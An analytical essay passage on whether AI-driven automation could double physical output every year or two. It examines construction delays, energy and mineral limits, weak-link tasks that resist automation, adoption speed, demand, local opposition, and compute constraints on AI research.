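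Binder replies that delays of ordinary length slow growth but do not prevent it. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is only about half the construction time. If plants run as in a wartime emergency and all output goes back into production, his model economy doubles in 10.6 months with no delays, and in 17 months if buildings take four years to build (an average wait of two years).

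A build-out this fast would require investors to start projects long before anyone needs them. If the economy doubled every year, a chip plant that takes three years to build would have to be planned for an economy eight times as large as when work began. A mine that takes 16 years would have to be planned for one about 65,000 times as large, and nobody would finance mines on that scale. Companies could cut the wait to a few years by expanding existing mines and developing deposits they have already found. But yearly doubling would still require governments to approve mines and power lines several times faster than most do now.

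### Electricity, fuel and metals

The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 4 percent more than the year before. At that pace, generation doubles in about 18 years. Doubling it in about four years, the length of Binder's fastest transition, would require growth of 19 percent a year. China came fairly close between 2000 and 2006, when it doubled its generation at about 13 percent a year, using human workers and mostly coal.

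Binder argues that scarce minerals would not stop an industrial explosion, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and even large increases in its cost do little harm. His model supports this for metals. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment per ton, the doubling time would rise from 10.6 months by about a week. The same change in oil and gas would raise the doubling time to 20 months.

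Fuel is therefore the harder problem. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time in the same model is about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and batteries, at the prices Binder expects in 2030. His overall estimate of the doubling time without fossil fuels is closer to two years than one.

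The solar figure is probably too low, since it includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader of the series objected that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. Consumption matters even more, because if people used half of what the solar-powered economy made, that economy would take about three years to double, slightly too slow to count as explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. Together, clean energy and ordinary consumption could reduce explosive growth to two or three times China's fastest rate.

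Metals run short later, though sooner than the usual estimates. The table uses figures for reserves and yearly output that Binder collected from the US Geological Survey and related sources. Reserves are known deposits that companies can mine profitably today.

| Mineral | Yearly output | Reserves | Reserves last at today's output | Reserves last if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
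| Copper | 23 million tons | 980 million tons | 43 years | 8 years |
| Nickel | 3.7 million tons | 130 million tons | 35 years | 7 years |
| Iron ore | 2.5 billion tons | 190 billion tons | 76 years | 10 years |
| Bauxite, for aluminium | 450 million tons | 29 billion tons | 64 years | 9 years |
| Lithium | 0.24 million tons | 30 million tons | 125 years | 11 years |

Mining poorer deposits would extend these times. Geologists estimate total copper resources at five to six billion tons, about six times the reserves, but under steady doubling that would add only five years. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need ore with 0.15 percent copper, and more than three times as much mining equipment per ton of copper. At around 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary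 rock instead of in separate grains of ore, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Manufacturers would switch to other materials long before that. Aluminium wire carries the same current as copper wire at half the weight, though it has to be thicker, and aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. Substitution is a good answer to the worry about copper, but it works less well for an industry that has to redesign millions of motors and transformers while doubling in size.

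The most basic limits are further off. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates that energy use could grow about a thousandfold, based on the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and built-up land about a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that such limits still allow explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. The 20-year figure is slightly generous, because a hundredfold rise spread evenly over that period is only 26 percent a year. To average 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth, the rise would have to happen in about 17 and a half years.

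### The tasks that machines cannot do

The economist Charles Jones thinks unautomated tasks will hold back growth for decades. US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the combustion engine and the internet (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones attributes this to "weak links", tasks that limit the whole when they are in short supply. On this view, the large gains arrive only after nearly all the weak links are gone.

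Binder accepts that a few tasks may resist automation but thinks they matter little. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. He expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, get a much smaller gain from what looks like the same case. If machines do 95 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity and can never do the rest, output rises 3.6-fold. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, meaning that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. The gain is then

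20^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 3.6.

The two results differ because this formula leaves the same amount of labour on the remaining tasks, while Binder moves everyone to them. Erdil and Besiroglu's review has a formula that allows for both effects. If *f* is the share of tasks left to people and σ is the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)).

With one task in 20 left and an elasticity of 0.3, that is 72, which is Binder's 20 multiplied by Jones and Tonetti's 3.6.

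| Elasticity of substitution | Same labour on the remaining tasks | All workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tasks cannot replace one another) | no gain | 20x |
| 0.3 | 3.6x | 72x |
| 0.5 | 20x | 400x |

The right-hand column assumes that a lawyer or a machinist can do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of this work include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. If retraining only doubled the number of people who could do these jobs well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about sevenfold. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in less than three years.

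Automating office work alone would also fall far short of an explosion in output, which is why premise 5 depends on robots. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited amounts of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain would be about 48 percent if every freed office worker did manual work as productively as today's manual workers, with no new machines.

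Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's full simulation, however, workers move between tasks, and the speed of automation makes the larger difference. If machines improve relative to people by 3.6 percent a year, the pace of the past 70 years, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve by 9.5 percent a year, as those in the computer industry do, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

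Jones and Tonetti fit their model to past machines, each of which did a few tasks while people did the rest. A general AI that could learn most jobs would break that pattern. Their slower simulation is therefore a forecast that no such AI will arrive soon, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if one did.

Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP. Whether AI can replace babysitters has a large effect on GDP but none on how fast factories can build factories. His argument is strong if the tasks that are hard to automate are in childcare. It is much weaker if they include mending power lines or servicing the machines that print chips, because one essential repair job that machines could not do would limit steel production as surely as it limited GDP.

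He also relies on the last tasks being automated in time. A 20-fold increase takes a little over four doublings. If the first takes four years, the second two, and the rest about 15 months each, researchers would have about nine years to automate tasks they had until then been unable to automate. If they failed, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

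Whether human labour remains a bottleneck in economic models of automation depends on their assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that at least one essential physical task is too expensive to automate, so human labour remains a bottleneck even with unlimited computing. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes that data from automated tasks helps to automate others. If every task is connected to the rest in this way, automation is eventually complete and growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. But the same model allows a long period in which machines take over a few data-rich industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

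Checking AI's work may be among the last tasks to be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the true limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI does. AI could inspect the bridges and chemical plants it builds, but after the first serious accident a government might well require human inspectors, and the number of inspectors would then limit how many plants could open.

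### How quickly firms would adopt it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that general-purpose technologies take decades to change an economy, even when invention is fast. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only when they rebuilt the factory so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as they are in power stations and chemical plants.

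People have taken up AI much faster than that. In a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, nearly 40 percent of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20 percent after two years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Opening an app is also much easier than rebuilding a factory, so the survey is weak evidence of how fast heavy industry would change.

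Binder's better argument is that AI workers would be more like skilled recruits than a new kind of machine, because a firm could give them a job without first redesigning it. An automated industry also doesn't have to convert existing firms, since a few investors could build new plants around robots and buy whatever else they needed from other companies. They would avoid the conversion that was the slowest part of electrification, but they would still need permits and have to wait for a grid connection.

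Adoption would have to be very slow to prevent explosive growth. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, output rises 10,000-fold, spread evenly over 80 years, which is growth of about 12 percent a year. Growth would average at least 30 percent a year only if the same rise took no more than 35 years. They think full automation would take at most about 30 to 40 years once AI noticeably affects the economy.

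Growth would also be uneven, because each remaining task becomes more valuable as the others get cheap. In one scenario, firms automate 1 percent of all tasks each year, machines do those tasks in unlimited quantity, and freed workers move to the tasks that are left. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output quadruples in the first 50 years. That is under 3 percent a year, which an observer at the time could take as evidence that AI was a normal technology. Between years 90 and 95, output grows 32 percent a year and quadruples in just those five years.

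### Who would buy the output

The build-out could slow if there were too few buyers for what it produced. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this concern by asking who would buy a car every other day. At first, buyers would be easy to find. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings.

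Many of those people could not pay. If robots pushed down wages, the income from production would go to whoever owned the robots, and the poorest would get more goods only through taxes, gifts or shares in the machines. The owners might prefer to buy more factories. Other readers replied that governments in an arms race could also use almost any amount of output. Binder expects competition to encourage heavy investment, because if two countries started out equal, one that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of one that reinvested half after two years.

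Private investors have a reason to hold back, however. If an industry's supply doubles every year, a company that takes two years to build a factory will sell into a market with four times the supply. Unless demand grows as fast, the price may fall below what the company needs to repay its loans. A state that wanted industrial power could ignore the losses for a long time, but a private boom could end in a crash even if the robots worked perfectly.

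Falling prices also make GDP grow less than physical output. Suppose an economy spends $20 on manufactured goods and $80 on services that people must provide. The quantity of goods then rises 100-fold, their price falls by 99 percent and the services stay the same. Total spending is still $100. At the old prices, the value of output has risen almost 21-fold. Statistical agencies keep updating the prices they use, so their measure of real GDP would rise only about 2.5-fold.

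Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. He is right that tons of steel and numbers of drones matter more than GDP for military power. But a 2.5-fold rise also fairly describes how much better off people would be if they mostly wanted nurses and teachers. An economist's forecast of modest growth and an engineer's forecast of a hundred times as many machines could therefore describe the same economy.

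### Local opposition and national refusal

Public opposition can also block construction. The news service Heatmap counted at least 25 US data-centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Residents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. The cancelled projects would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the average power that all US data centres used in 2024.

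A developer who loses one site can often find another, so these cancellations overstate the loss of computing. Binder similarly argues that if one state bans the robots, the build-out will move to another, and the permissive states will collect the profits. Data centres and factories can be built elsewhere, but copper deposits can't be moved, and a power line that crosses ten counties may need the consent of all ten. Local opposition is therefore likely to be most effective against mines and power lines, which already take the longest to build.

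A country's refusal to take part would slow the build-out less than the country's size suggests. Suppose countries with a quarter of the world's industry refuse, while industry in the others doubles every two years. The others would reach the original world total in ten months. If countries with 90 percent of industry refused, the rest would take just under seven years, provided they could make everything they needed.

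A small group of countries that controlled products others can't quickly copy could slow the build-out more than a large group that controlled only ordinary factories. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If either refused to sell, it could delay everyone else until they copied the technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions on AI would last. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. Smugglers took out machines, workers and blueprints anyway, and Parliament abandoned the policy as futile. Because the economic and military rewards of AI would be so large, they expect its regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the regulation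 of nuclear energy.

In the English case, the government was trying to stop foreigners from copying a technology. That is harder than stopping construction at home, because a smuggled blueprint is far harder to find than an automated steelworks. Rich countries have also held back nuclear power for decades while rivals built reactors, so governments do sometimes give up growth for safety. That would be harder if a rival's output doubled every year, since a two-year head start would then mean four times the production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in this race. Those states can override local objections to a mine or a power line, and their rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

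### How slow construction would slow AI research

The same shortages would hold back the AI meant to run the factories. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and that a lack of power or capital, or slow economic growth, may limit compute in future. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. If their consumption doubled every year, in a little over six years it would equal all the electricity generated worldwide in 2024. Better chips would postpone that point, but computing cannot keep growing several-fold a year for long unless the power supply also grows quickly.

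Shortages could slow AI progress substantially. Suppose better methods and more training compute contribute equally to progress, and researchers and experiments contribute equally to finding better methods. If shortages cut the growth of training compute from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, and the growth of compute for experiments from threefold to 1.5-fold, AI would improve at a little under half its earlier pace. Automated researchers might make up the difference, but they would need some of the same scarce chips.

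Slower AI research would delay the robots that could build power stations faster. The delay would be much shorter if AI self-improvement could accelerate on existing hardware, because AI systems could then improve robots and production methods while the next power stations still lacked permits.
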